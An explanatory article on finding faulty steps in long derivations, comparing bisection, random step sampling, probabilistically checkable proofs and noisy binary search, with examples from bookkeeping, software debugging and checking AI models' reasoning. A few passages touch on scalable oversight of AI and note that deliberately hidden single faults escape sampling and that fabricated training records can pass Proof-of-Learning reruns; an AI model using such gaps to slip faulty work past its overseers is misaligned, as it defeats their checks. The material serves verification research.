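# Finding the faulty step in a long derivation: bisection and random step sampling

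## Long derivations, steps and intermediate states

A derivation is a chain of reasoning or calculation that leads from a problem to a conclusion in numbered steps. Mathematical proofs have this form, and so do sets of accounts, the runs of a computer program and the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. One bad step can spoil everything after it and can be hard to find among several hundred. A checker who doesn't have time to examine every step can examine a few at random. The checker can also test an intermediate result, use the outcome to decide whether the fault lies before or after it, and repeat the process on that side until one step is left. Programmers call this halving search bisection.

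Some derivations are written so that a computer can check every step, and no one has to choose which steps to check. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every inference. Within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the whole library without errors, and several independently written programs had checked the exported proof. But few derivations come in that form. Turning ordinary mathematical prose into Lean is hard, as Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues point out in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), and much written reasoning is not mathematics.

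### Steps and states

A step is one inference, operation or action. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples squaring both sides of an equation and booking a flight from Chicago to Sydney. Where one step ends and the next begins is partly a matter of choice, so a step number can locate a fault only once the steps have been marked off and numbered. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions that language models had written to mathematics problems, and asked experts to mark the earliest error in each. Some models had split their solutions into fragments too short to be complete thoughts, and others had put several inferences into one long paragraph, so a language model redrew the paragraph breaks before the experts started.

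The prefix of a derivation is the steps from its start to a given point. The state at that point is everything the prefix has established that later steps rely on. In a running account, the state is a single number, the balance. In a piece of reasoning, it is usually more than the last line. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, include the intermediate results, the open branches and the constraints in force. In one of their examples, a model solving a logic puzzle splits the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 90 it draws a conclusion that contradicts the assumption of the case it is working on. A scoring model that grades individual steps accepted step 90 but flagged step 112, a correct retraction.

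A checker can check a derivation in two ways. In a step check, the checker takes whatever the step cites as given and decides whether the step follows from it. In a state check, the checker decides whether the state at some point is correct, ideally without rereading the earlier steps. The two checks can give very different results. For example, suppose a bookkeeper keeps a short account with an opening balance of 100 and makes one mistake, at step 3.

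| Step | Entry | What the bookkeeper writes | Step check | Correct balance | State check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | 100 + 20 = 120 | valid | 120 | good |
| 2 | −5 | 120 − 5 = 115 | valid | 115 | good |
| 3 | +30 | 115 + 30 = 155 | faulty | 145 | bad |
| 4 | −12 | 155 − 12 = 143 | valid | 133 | bad |
| 5 | +40 | 143 + 40 = 183 | valid | 173 | bad |

Steps 4 and 5 contain no mistake, and anyone who checks 155 − 12 will rightly pass it. But the balance is wrong from step 3 to the end, so one faulty step has produced three bad states. In a longer account it would have produced more.

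The step check is the more local of the two. Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it, and that set is often small. Language models identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately when they checked each step against its premises alone. However, a step check does not show whether the premises are true. Balcan and colleagues therefore require their verifier to judge the latest step correctly only if the earlier steps are sound. After a fault, it may return any answer.

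For the same reason, most of this literature looks for the first faulty step, the earliest step that does not follow from the problem and the steps before it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solver that finds x = 2 where the right value is 3, then applies valid algebra to the 2. Whether the later lines are "correct" is debatable. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) leaves their correctness undefined. Mukherjee and colleagues call them accumulation errors and reserve "native error" for a slip like the one at step 3.

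Which step counts as the earliest error depends partly on the marking rules. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if the solution's validity depends on it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest false claim in AI-written physics solutions. They did not mark a plausible claim as false just because the solver had left out the proof, and they did not penalize a solver for trying an approach and dropping it if the solver stated nothing false in the process. If a solution skips a necessary proof at step 4 and miscalculates at step 9, its first faulty step could be 4 under Zheng and colleagues' rules and 9 under Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues'.

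An error may show up at a later step than the one that introduced it. A shopkeeper who trusts the 183 at step 5 and writes a cheque for 180 will learn from the bank that something is wrong, two steps after the slip. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, find the same gap in language models' reasoning. A checker who reads forward may accept the passage that introduces a defect, because it looks plausible in context, and reject a later passage that only inherits it.

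Programmers have long used a test that separates the two. In algorithmic debugging, which Ehud Shapiro proposed in 1982, a program has returned a wrong result and the user tells the debugger which intermediate results were expected. A wrong intermediate result does not prove that the code that produced it is faulty, since that code may have received bad inputs. Caballero, Riesco and Silva explain in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (2017) that the error lies in a computation that produced a wrong result from correct ones. In a derivation, this is a step with a good state before it and a bad state after it. Only step 3 in the table fits this description.

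### Detecting, locating and estimating

Detection means finding out that a derivation contains a fault, and localization means finding out which step is faulty. Yeadon and colleagues score them separately because a reader can rightly reject a solution and still blame the wrong line. Judging steps one by one is also easier than finding the first bad one. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test built on the logs of AI agents that use software tools, the strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. The paper's tentative explanation is that an early mistake causes others, and it is easier to recognize that a late step is wrong than to trace the errors back to the first one.

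In estimation, the checker wants to know how common faults are, and may not care where any particular one is. Auditors do this routinely. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, gives an example in which an auditor examines every twentieth item out of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 in those 50 items. Since the sample is 5% of the items, the auditor projects overstatements of $60,000 for the whole, without locating the other $57,000.

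Random step sampling is designed for estimation. It can also detect faults when there are many of them, but if there are few, a sample with no faults is weaker evidence that the derivation is correct the longer the derivation is, as Bańka and Chudziak (2026) show for AI-generated texts in *More Claims, Less Evidence*. Sampling locates a fault only if the sample includes the faulty step, and in a derivation with several faults, the one it finds may not be the earliest.

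Bisection is designed to locate a fault after detection, so the search begins from a state that the checker already knows to be bad. It does not show how common faults are, because it returns one step whether the derivation contains one fault or fifty. Debuggers generally accept this limit. Caballero and colleagues describe the usual routine as finding one bug, correcting it, running the program again and starting a new search if the result is still wrong.

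### The two procedures

Random step sampling needs a derivation of n steps and a budget of b checks.

```
draw b different step numbers at random from 1 to n
for each number k:
    check step k, taking what it cites as given
report the faulty steps found
report the share of checked steps that were faulty
```

Bisection needs a derivation of n steps whose starting state (state 0) is good and whose final state (state n) is bad.

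```
good = 0
bad  = n
while bad - good is more than 1:
    mid = the whole number halfway between good and bad
    if state mid is correct:  good = mid
    otherwise:                bad  = mid
report step bad
```

Shapiro had already suggested a halving strategy for debugging, called divide-and-query. Many programmers now meet the idea in Git, a program that keeps the successive versions of a piece of software. The user gives Git's "bisect" command one version that worked and one that does not. Git then picks a version about halfway between them for the user to test, and reports how many versions and tests remain. In the manual's example, 675 versions and roughly ten tests remain at first, and these fall to 337 and nine after the user tests one version.

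### A fault at step 700

Suppose a bookkeeper keeps a running account with 1,024 entries, adding or subtracting one entry at each step and writing down the new balance. The bookkeeper makes one error, at step 700, which makes the balance 10 too high. The first 699 balances are right. The remaining 325 are all 10 too high, although 324 of the steps that produced them are correct. The checker knows that the opening balance is right and the final total is wrong, and starts by checking the balance in the middle.

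| State check | Balance after step | Verdict | Steps still under suspicion | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | good | 513–1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 768 | bad | 513–768 | 256 |
| 3 | 640 | good | 641–768 | 128 |
| 4 | 704 | bad | 641–704 | 64 |
| 5 | 672 | good | 673–704 | 32 |
| 6 | 688 | good | 689–704 | 16 |
| 7 | 696 | good | 697–704 | 8 |
| 8 | 700 | bad | 697–700 | 4 |
| 9 | 698 | good | 699–700 | 2 |
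| 10 | 699 | good | 700 | 1 |

The eighth check finds a bad balance after step 700, but the slip could still be at step 697, 698, 699 or 700. Finding a good balance after step 699 narrows it to step 700. If the checker wants to see the slip itself, one step check on that line will show it.

Someone who uses the same ten checks on randomly chosen steps has a 10 in 1,024 chance, or about 1%, of checking step 700. In the other 99% of cases, all ten sums are valid and don't show where to look next, because a valid sum at step 300 gives no information about step 700.

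However, comparing ten state checks with ten step checks favors bisection, because a state check can take much more work. A step check on line 512 is one addition. Confirming the balance after step 512 is just as quick if a bank statement gives the figure for that day, but without one the checker may have to redo 512 additions. In that case bisection is slower than checking every step in order. The first two state checks alone would take 768 additions, while a checker working forward from step 1 would reach the slip after 700.

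The comparison also assumes that the two kinds of check are equally reliable. An error in checking a step affects the judgment of only that line, whereas an error in checking the balance after step 512 sends the rest of the search into the wrong half of the account.

It also assumes the checker knows that the final total is wrong, which bisection requires but random sampling does not. If the checker wrongly believes that a correct account is faulty, the procedure above gives ten good verdicts in a row and then blames step 1,024. The opposite mistake, trusting a derivation because its final answer is correct, may be more common in practice. Of the 107 faulty physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues identified, 24 had reached the correct final answer. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8%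 of those in their hardest set, which contains Olympiad-level mathematics problems. A checker who looks only at the final answer can't bisect any of these faulty solutions, because bisection has to start from a state known to be bad.

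## What random step sampling can and cannot find

A checker who knows of no bad state cannot start a bisection, but can still draw steps at random. The chance of success depends mostly on how many steps are faulty. Suppose K of a derivation's n steps are faulty and the checker draws m different steps. The first draw misses every fault with probability (n − K)/n, the next with probability (n − K − 1)/(n − 1), and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance of missing every time, so:

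```
chance of hitting at least one fault
  = 1 − (n−K)/n × (n−K−1)/(n−1) × … × (n−K−m+1)/(n−m+1)
```

With a single fault, almost everything cancels and the chance is m/n. For the account with 1,024 entries, the formula gives these figures:

| Faulty steps among 1,024 | Chance that 10 checks hit one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 973 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 795 |
| 10 | 9.4% | 264 |
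| 102 (about a tenth) | 65% | 29 |

Finding a bookkeeper's single mistake by random sampling takes nearly as much work as reading the whole account. If a tenth of the entries are wrong, 29 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, even in an account with a million entries. Sampling therefore works well for careless errors, which become more numerous as a derivation gets longer, but poorly for a single fault hidden on purpose, which becomes harder to find.

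### When the checker makes mistakes

The figures above assume that the checker recognizes every faulty step. If the checker overlooks one fault in five, the chance of finding a single fault drops from m/n to 0.8 × m/n. Even checking all 1,024 steps will then find the fault only 80% of the time.

False alarms are a bigger problem when faults are rare. A checker who wrongly flags 2% of correct steps will raise about 20 false alarms over the whole account, which contains one real fault. Checking fewer steps reduces the number of false alarms but doesn't make a flag more trustworthy. In ten checks, the checker can expect 0.2 false alarms and 0.01 real faults, so a flagged step is still about 20 times more likely to be correct than faulty. If a tenth of the steps are faulty, 29 checks should turn up about three real faults and half a false alarm.

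Even a tiny false alarm rate adds up for a checker who reads every step. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly flags one correct step in a thousand. It will pass a correct 60-step proof 94% of the time. At the same rate, it would pass a correct 1,024-step derivation only 36% of the time, but it would pass a sample of 29 of those steps 97% of the time.

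Actual error rates can be much higher, and they depend on what the checker is looking for. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), language models judged whole chains of reasoning, some with deliberate omissions. They caught 31% of the omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error. Both prompts produced false alarms on 20% of the sound chains. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50%. These rates are per chain, so they can't be used directly in a calculation about individual steps.

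### What sampling does not need

Random step sampling doesn't require a known wrong answer, and the steps don't have to form a single sequence, as long as each one shows what it relies on. Checkers don't have to judge an intermediate state or have an opponent point out where to look. Since no check depends on the result of another, 29 people could do 29 checks at the same time.

Even a modest sample gives a rough estimate of the fault rate. If 100 random checks turn up five faulty steps, the best estimate is 5%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 11%. That interval would be about the same for a derivation 100 times as long. If the checker's own error rates are known, they can be taken into account:

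```
estimated share of faulty steps
  = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)
```

If a checker flags 80% of faulty steps and 2% of correct ones, five flags in 100 checks suggest a fault rate of about 3.8%.

Another advantage is that the party being checked cannot predict which steps the checker will draw. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, use this to check whether a scientist trained a neural network as reported. The scientist divides the training run into short segments, saves the network's state at the start and end of each, and publishes a commitment, a short value that would no longer match if anyone altered the saved data. The verifier then draws segments using a random number generated after the commitment, reruns each one from its saved start state, and compares the result with its saved end state.

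If the scientist has fabricated a share s of the segments, k draws will catch at least one fake with probability at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. Five draws catch a fake 97% of the time if half the segments are fabricated, but only 0.5% of the time if one in a thousand is. This guarantee holds only if the draws stay secret until the scientist has committed to the whole run and if rerunning a fabricated segment exposes it. More draws don't help if a fake passes every time. Nguyen and colleagues cite attacks on an earlier scheme, Proof-of-Learning, in which a cheat constructs records that pass the rerun with less computation than honest training.

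### Why a clean sample can mean so little

Suppose a checker thinks a 1,024-step derivation is equally likely to contain exactly one fault or none. If the checker examines ten random steps and finds nothing wrong, the probability of a fault falls from 50% to 49.8%. After 512 steps with no fault found, it is still 33%.

A clean sample is good evidence that faults are uncommon. After 29 clean checks, the checker can reasonably rule out that a tenth of the steps are faulty. But a derivation with one fault in 1,000 steps would pass the same 29 checks 97% of the time, and if the conclusion depends on every step, that one fault is enough to leave it unproven. A low error rate matters less in an audit, because a few small misstatements barely change a total.

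Some documents outside mathematics are just as fragile. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a legal contract drafted by an AI model. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but having experts read every draft closely would be far too expensive.

### Rewriting a proof so that sampling works

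Computer scientists have found a way around this for mathematical proofs. They change the way the proof is written, rather than drawing more steps, so that an attempted proof of a false claim can't contain just one fault. The result is a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP.

Madhu Sudan's review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* starts from a proof format in which errors are easy to point out but not easy to find. Any claim that a statement has a proof of a certain length can be turned into a long logical formula whose clauses have three variables each. A proof is then a set of true-or-false values for the variables that satisfies every clause. A checker can test a random clause by reading three bits. But for some false claims, all but one of the formula's n clauses can be satisfied, so the chance of catching the error is again only about 1/n.

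The PCP theorem (1992) removes the dependence on n. It guarantees a proof format in which reading a fixed number of bits gives a checker a fixed chance of catching any false claim, however long the proof is. If each round of checking catches a false claim half the time, the claim has less than one chance in a million of surviving 20 rounds. Moshkovitz explains in *The Tale of the PCP Theorem* that one wrong implication can invalidate an ordinary proof, whereas a false conclusion in the new format makes almost all the implications wrong.

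A toy example shows how one error can spread. Suppose a derivation contains two additions, 2 + 1 = 3 and 4 + 1 = 6, and the second is wrong. The writer then has to make three rows, one each for the first numbers, the second numbers and the claimed sums, and continue each row in equal steps up to position 100.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | … | 200 |
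| Second number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 |
| Claimed sum | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | … | 300 |
| Correct sum | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | … | 201 |

The claimed sum is now wrong at 99 of the 100 positions, so a checker who tests one at random will almost certainly notice. A dishonest writer could try to avoid this by entering the correct sum everywhere except at position 2. But then the row no longer rises in equal steps, and a checker who works out the value at position 2 from two other randomly chosen positions will almost always get 5 instead of the false 6.

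The trick works because two different straight lines meet in at most one point. Real PCPs use polynomials of low degree in several variables, and any two different ones differ almost everywhere. In the version Moshkovitz outlines, the checker has to check that a polynomial adds up to zero over a large grid of points. The proof's writer supplies tables of partial sums, and simple equations link each table to the next. The checker tests a few random points to check that the tables are close to low-degree polynomials, then tests the equations at random points. For a grid with six variables and ten values per variable, her formula gives 79 readings instead of a million, and further rounds of the same idea reduce the number to two. Researchers are still simplifying the argument. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (2026) combines polynomials with the Hadamard code, another way of spreading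 out differences.

The writer has to re-encode the proof and commit to the new version before the checker chooses where to look, so a checker can't apply the method to a proof or a model's reasoning as it stands. The method also detects errors without locating them. In the toy example, the checker can't tell from a wrong sum at position 57 that the original slip was at position 2.

### Steps that depend on human judgement

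Re-encoding also requires an exact rule for every step. The rule for addition works the same at position 57 as at position 2, even though the original derivation had no position 57. A step such as "a judge would read this clause as binding" has no such rule. The checker can show a judge the real clauses, but it can't show one at position 57 because none exists.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat human judgement as a black box, which gives answers but can't be inspected. They point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that consult a black box. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, explain the idea behind results of this kind, including those of Chiesa and Liu (2020). Suppose two black boxes differ in their answer to just one question, chosen at random from a huge number, and a computation's result depends on that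 answer. A checker who asks far fewer questions than the computation does will almost never ask that one, and so can't tell which result is correct. Barbara and colleagues prove that for some computations with a random black box, no checking method of this kind works if the checker asks only a vanishing share of the questions the computation asks, even if the checker can question the prover, and even if the prover has limited computing power.

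Human judgement is not random, so these results don't rule out every shortcut for checking it. But a shortcut has to rely on some known regularity, either in the answers or in the way the conclusion depends on them. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) covers robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small share of the black box's answers are wrong. To get a false output past the checker, a cheat has to falsify more than that share. Faults are then common enough for random search to find, as in the favorable case at the start of this section. If the output can withstand a share ε of wrong answers, on the order of 1/ε checks are enough.

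*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a computation that uses a simple image classifier as the black box. The classifier guessed which digit a picture showed from six of its pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over up to 67 million guesses. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, and the chance of accepting a false result was at most about one in a trillion. For the largest votes, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly. The verifier must also be able to return the prover to an earlier saved state, so that the prover can't use earlier questions to adjust its answers.

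Random step sampling is ideal for a majority vote, where no single guess matters much, but poorly suited to a contract that fails if one clause is wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This makes each judgement more reliable, but it does little for a conclusion that depends on all of them. If three people judge each of 1,024 clauses, two wrong answers on the same clause still make the majority wrong, and random checks of the 3,072 answers would be very unlikely to find either.

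## What bisection guarantees, with reliable and unreliable checks

In the 1,024-entry account, bisection found a single error that random step sampling would almost certainly have missed. But bisection doesn't always find the first faulty step, and one wrong verdict from the checker can lead it to a step that contains no error.

### Why the search ends at a faulty step

Throughout the search, the stretch has a good state at its left end and a bad one at its right end. This is true at the start, and each check keeps it true because a good state becomes the new left end and a bad state becomes the new right end. When the two ends are one step apart, that step goes from a good state to a bad one. A valid step can't do that, so the step must be faulty.

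The number of checks is log2(n), rounded up. That makes 10 for 1,024 steps and 20 for about a million.

The states that the checker skips can switch between good and bad any number of times, and the search will still end at a faulty step. But that step may not be the first faulty one, or the one that caused the wrong result.

Bisection also overlooks a faulty step that happens to give a correct result. For example, a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. A step check would reject the method, but bisection uses state checks, which would accept the result, so it would never report that step.

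### When the reported step is the first faulty one

The search finds the first faulty step if that step makes the state bad and every later state stays bad. All the states before the fault are good, because only valid steps lead to them, so the state changes from good to bad only once, and the search must end there. An account with a single error meets this condition, since every later balance is off by the same amount.

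The condition fails when a later step repairs an earlier error. Suppose the bookkeeper enters 10 too much at one step and subtracts it later. The table shows two accounts that each have a repaired error and a further error at step 700, and one account in which two errors cancel.

| Errors in the balance | Wrong balances | Step that bisection reports |
|---|---|---|
| +10 at step 200, −10 at 300, +10 at 700 | 200–299 and 700–1,024 | 700 |
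| +10 at step 500, −10 at 600, +10 at 700 | 500–599 and 700–1,024 | 500 |
| +10 at step 200, −10 at 700 | 200–699 | none |

The balance after step 512 is good because step 300 repaired the error at step 200. The search therefore drops the first half of the account and makes the same ten checks as when step 700 was the only error. It misses the first faulty step, step 200, but finds step 700, which made the final total wrong.

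With the error at step 500 and the repair at 600, the balance after step 512 is bad, so the search moves into the first half. It finds good balances after steps 256, 384, 448, 480 and 496, bad ones after 504 and 500, and good ones after 498 and 499. It therefore reports step 500, which is the first faulty step. That step did not cause the wrong total, because the bookkeeper later undid the error.

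Fixing only step 500 can then make matters worse. The −10 at step 600 would cancel the error at step 700, so the final total would be right even though two entries were still wrong.

A bad state can also become good without anyone noticing the error. A solver may get 7 instead of 8 and then multiply by zero, or may prove a false lemma and never use it. The checker can avoid this problem by asking instead whether the first 512 steps contain a fault. If they do, every longer prefix does too, so bisection on this question always finds the first faulty step. But the checker may have to read all 512 steps to answer it, which is the work bisection was supposed to save.

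### Errors that cancel

In the account whose errors cancel, the opening balance and the final total are both right, so the search has no bad state to start from and the 500 wrong balances in between go unnoticed. If a bank statement happens to show that the balance after step 512 is wrong, the checker can bisect the first half to find step 200. Bisecting the second half leads to step 700, which turns a bad state into a good one. The checker then has to decide whether step 700 is a repair or another mistake.

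Without such a clue, the checker can cut the derivation into shorter stretches and test the ends of each. Maquoi, Bechet and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories*, did this to find where changes to five Java programs altered their energy use. Their tool divides a program's history into about 20 stretches and measures the versions at the ends. It drops a stretch if its ends show no significant difference, and halves the others. It would miss a rise and an equal fall within the same stretch.

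The halving search measured 230 versions instead of 1,932. For one program, Maker, it took two hours instead of 18 hours, but it found only 18 significant changes, whereas comparing every version with the next had found 114. Changes that cancelled each other out may explain part of the gap. Chance may also contribute, because at the 5% significance level the tool used, about 16 of the 319 comparisons between neighbouring versions would look significant even if nothing had changed.

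### When the checker is sometimes wrong

The guarantee also requires the checker to judge every state correctly. Bisection never revisits a decision, so a single wrong verdict makes it miss the faulty step. If each verdict has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

The checker's mistakes do the most damage early in the search. If it wrongly rejects the balance after step 512, the search moves into the first half of the account, where every balance is right. The next nine verdicts are correct, but the search ends by reporting step 512, a valid addition 188 lines before the slip. *Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions* (Buyukkalayci, Karakas and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of failure to splitting the search range into halves that don't overlap. Letting them overlap makes a wrong answer less likely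 to rule out the target, but the search then takes more checks.

The checker can detect a failed search by running a step check on the reported step. If the checker finds that step 512 is valid, at least one of the ten verdicts was mistaken, and the checker can start again. Each attempt takes ten state checks and one step check and has a 35% chance of success. If the step checks are reliable, the checker finds the fault after about 32 checks on average.

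Another remedy is to check each state several times and go with the majority. If each verdict is 90% reliable, the majority of five is correct 99.1% of the time. Ten such majorities take 50 checks and are all correct about 92% of the time. Stopping at each state as soon as three verdicts agree reduces the average total to about 33 checks.

Repetition becomes less efficient as derivations get longer, because a longer search needs more verdicts and each must be more reliable if all of them are to be right. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) shows that repetition takes on the order of d × log(d/Q) checks, where d is the number of checks needed without errors and Q is the acceptable chance of failure. Binary search can avoid the extra logarithm, though the paper proves that some problems can't, such as deciding whether a list of bits contains an even number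 of ones.

Before this search splits a stretch, it checks both ends again. If either verdict contradicts the earlier one, the search returns to the longer stretch it came from. Once it is down to a single step, it keeps rechecking that step and counts how often the checks confirm it. A wrong verdict therefore adds a few checks instead of ruining the search, and the total number of checks grows only in proportion to log(n/Q).

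### Noisy binary search

A more efficient approach is to keep a probability for every step and never rule any out. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this approach to Horstein, who worked on a communication problem in the 1960s. In that problem, a sender transmits a number over a channel that sometimes flips bits, and the sender can see which bits arrive. Each time, the sender transmits whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's current probability distribution.

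For a derivation with one fault, persistent bad states and a checker who errs with probability p, the procedure is:

```
give each of the n steps a probability of 1/n
repeat:
    find the state with about half the probability on each side
    check that state
    if the verdict is "bad":
        multiply the probabilities of the steps up to it by 1 − p
        multiply the probabilities of the later steps by p
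    if the verdict is "good": do the opposite
    rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1
until one step has a probability of at least 1 − δ
report that step
```

Here δ is the acceptable chance of reporting the wrong step. Suppose p is 10%, the fault is at step 700, and the checker gets the first verdict wrong.

| Check | Balance after step | Verdict | Probability that the fault is in steps 513–1,024 |
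|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | bad (mistaken) | 10% |
| 2 | 284 | good | 18% |
| 3 | 411 | good | 32% |
| 4 | 481 | good | 58% |

The checker keeps finding good balances in the half that seemed likely to contain the fault, so each check makes that half less likely to contain it. The search returns to the correct half with the fifth check, on the balance after step 585, whereas ordinary bisection would have stayed in the wrong half.

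The cost depends on how much information each verdict carries. Identifying one of 1,024 steps takes 10 bits. A fully reliable yes-or-no answer supplies one bit, and an unreliable one supplies less:

```
H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

information per check = 1 − H(p)
leading cost          = log2(n) / (1 − H(p))
```

H(p) is the entropy of the checker's errors, a measure of how unpredictable they are. At p = 10% it is 0.469, so each check supplies 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and the leading term in the number of checks is 10/0.531, or about 19. In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) explicitly treat the search as a communication problem, in which the number of the target position has to get through a noisy channel.

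The figure of 19 is asymptotic. It describes the cost well when n is so large that everything else is negligible, which is not the case at 1,024 steps. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, prove a bound that holds for any n. If the fault is equally likely to be at any step, the average number of checks is at most:

```
(log2(n) + log2(1/δ) + 3) / (1 − H(p))
```

For 1,024 steps, a 10% error rate and 95% confidence, this gives about 33 checks. If an opponent chose where to put the fault, a known method that randomly shifts the positions gives nearly the same result with some extra checks.

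| Chance that a verdict is right | Bits per check | Leading cost, 1,024 steps | Upper bound on the average cost, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.919 | 11 | 19 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 19 | 33 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 36 | 62 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 84 | 146 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 344 | 596 |

A checker who is right 60% of the time can still find the fault, but may need hundreds of checks. Reading the whole derivation may then take less work.

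No method can do much better on very long derivations. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, prove that any search allowed to be wrong with probability δ needs at least about (1 − δ) × log2(n)/(1 − H(p)) checks on average. The factor of 1 − δ arises because a searcher allowed to be wrong 5% of the time can guess without running any checks in almost 5% of cases.

These results took a long time to establish. Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974), in *An Interval Estimation Problem for Controlled Observations*, studied how to locate an unknown point when each measurement indicates, unreliably, which side the point is on. According to Dereniowski and colleagues, computer scientists overlooked this work for decades, probably because it was available only in Russian. Ben-Or and Hassidim later analyzed a similar search in *Quantum Search in an Ordered List via Adaptive Learning*, but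 Dereniowski and colleagues identify two gaps in their proofs. One is that the proof sorts the answers by position and then treats them as independent, even though the search used earlier answers to choose later positions.

Noisy binary search has little advantage over simpler methods for 1,024 steps but a larger advantage for a million steps, as these figures for a 90% reliable checker show.

| Method | 1,024 steps | About a million steps |
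|---|---|---|
| Plain bisection | 10 checks, 35% success | 20 checks, 12% success |
| Majority of five verdicts | 50 checks, 92% success | 100 checks, 84% success |
| Majority of seven verdicts | 70 checks, 97% success | 140 checks, 95% success |
| Restarting until a reliable step check confirms the fault | 32 checks on average | 173 checks on average |
| Noisy binary search, 95% confidence | at most 33 on average | at most 51 on average |

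### Software tests that fail at random

Google uses noisy binary search to find the changes that break its software. It doesn't run every test on every version, so when a test fails, any of several recent changes may have caused the failure. Some tests are also "flaky", meaning they can pass or fail on the same code. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary bisection with a search that accounts for flaky tests.

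They assume that only a failure can be false, so a single pass clears every change up to that version, whereas a failure only makes those changes more suspect. Their search also tracks the probability that the original failure was false and no change is to blame. Plain bisection can't reach that conclusion, because it assumes the version at the right-hand end is bad.

Of the 13,600 test failures in the study, about 40% were false alarms. On those, the noisy search was clearly more accurate than bisection and needed slightly fewer test runs. When a change really had broken the test, the noisy search was only slightly more accurate, at about 97.5% against 96.1% for bisection without reruns. Adding reruns to bisection helped at first, but accuracy levelled off while the number of test runs kept rising.

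The search can also start from unequal probabilities. Google's version gives more weight to changes in files closely connected to the test, which reduced the number of test runs but did not improve accuracy. The comparison with bisection may somewhat favor the new method, because the study took its verified cases from a production system that already used that method.

Very rare random failures are still a problem. V8, Google's JavaScript engine, has a bisection tool that first works out how many times to repeat a test, but the *Flake bisect* documentation warns that this can fail for "one-in-a-million flakes". Such a test would need about three million runs to have a 95% chance of failing at least once.

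### When the checker repeats the same mistake

All the calculations above assume that errors are independent. Gu, Li and Xu (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, where every answer has the same fixed chance of being wrong, even when a question is repeated. A test that fails because of a random timing problem may come close to this, but a checker who misunderstands a rule of algebra will make the same mistake each time they read the step.

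Suppose a checker misjudges 10% of states and always gives the same verdict on the same state. Checking each state five times then takes 50 checks instead of ten, and the chance of success stays at 35%. If half of the errors recur on every check and half are random, repetition can remove only the random half, so the chance of success can't rise above 0.95^10, or 60%.

Waiting between checks can help if the shared cause is temporary. A test may fail because of the time of day or a fault in some other system, and reruns a few minutes later would fail for the same reason. Henderson and colleagues therefore repeated the verification of their results 17 hours later.

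Some states are also harder to judge than others. A state right after a fault may look almost normal, and the consequences may take many steps to become obvious. Karp and Kleinberg studied a version of noisy binary search in 2007 that allows for this. Given a row of coins, each at least as likely to land heads as the one before, the task is to find where the chance of heads crosses a chosen threshold. Gretta and Price compare this to finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Doses close to the right one give the least reliable answers, so a searcher has to settle for a dose that is close enough.

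In a derivation, the checker's verdict may not change at the faulty step. Suppose the fault is at step 700. The checker rejects each earlier state in 10% of checks and the state just after step 700 in 20%, and the rejection rate then rises steadily to 90% at step 740, first exceeding 50% at step 718. With enough checks per state, a majority vote will accept the state after step 717 and reject the state after step 718, so the search will reliably end at step 718. Adding more checks won't correct this error. Wang and colleagues found this gap between where a model's error begins and where it shows up.

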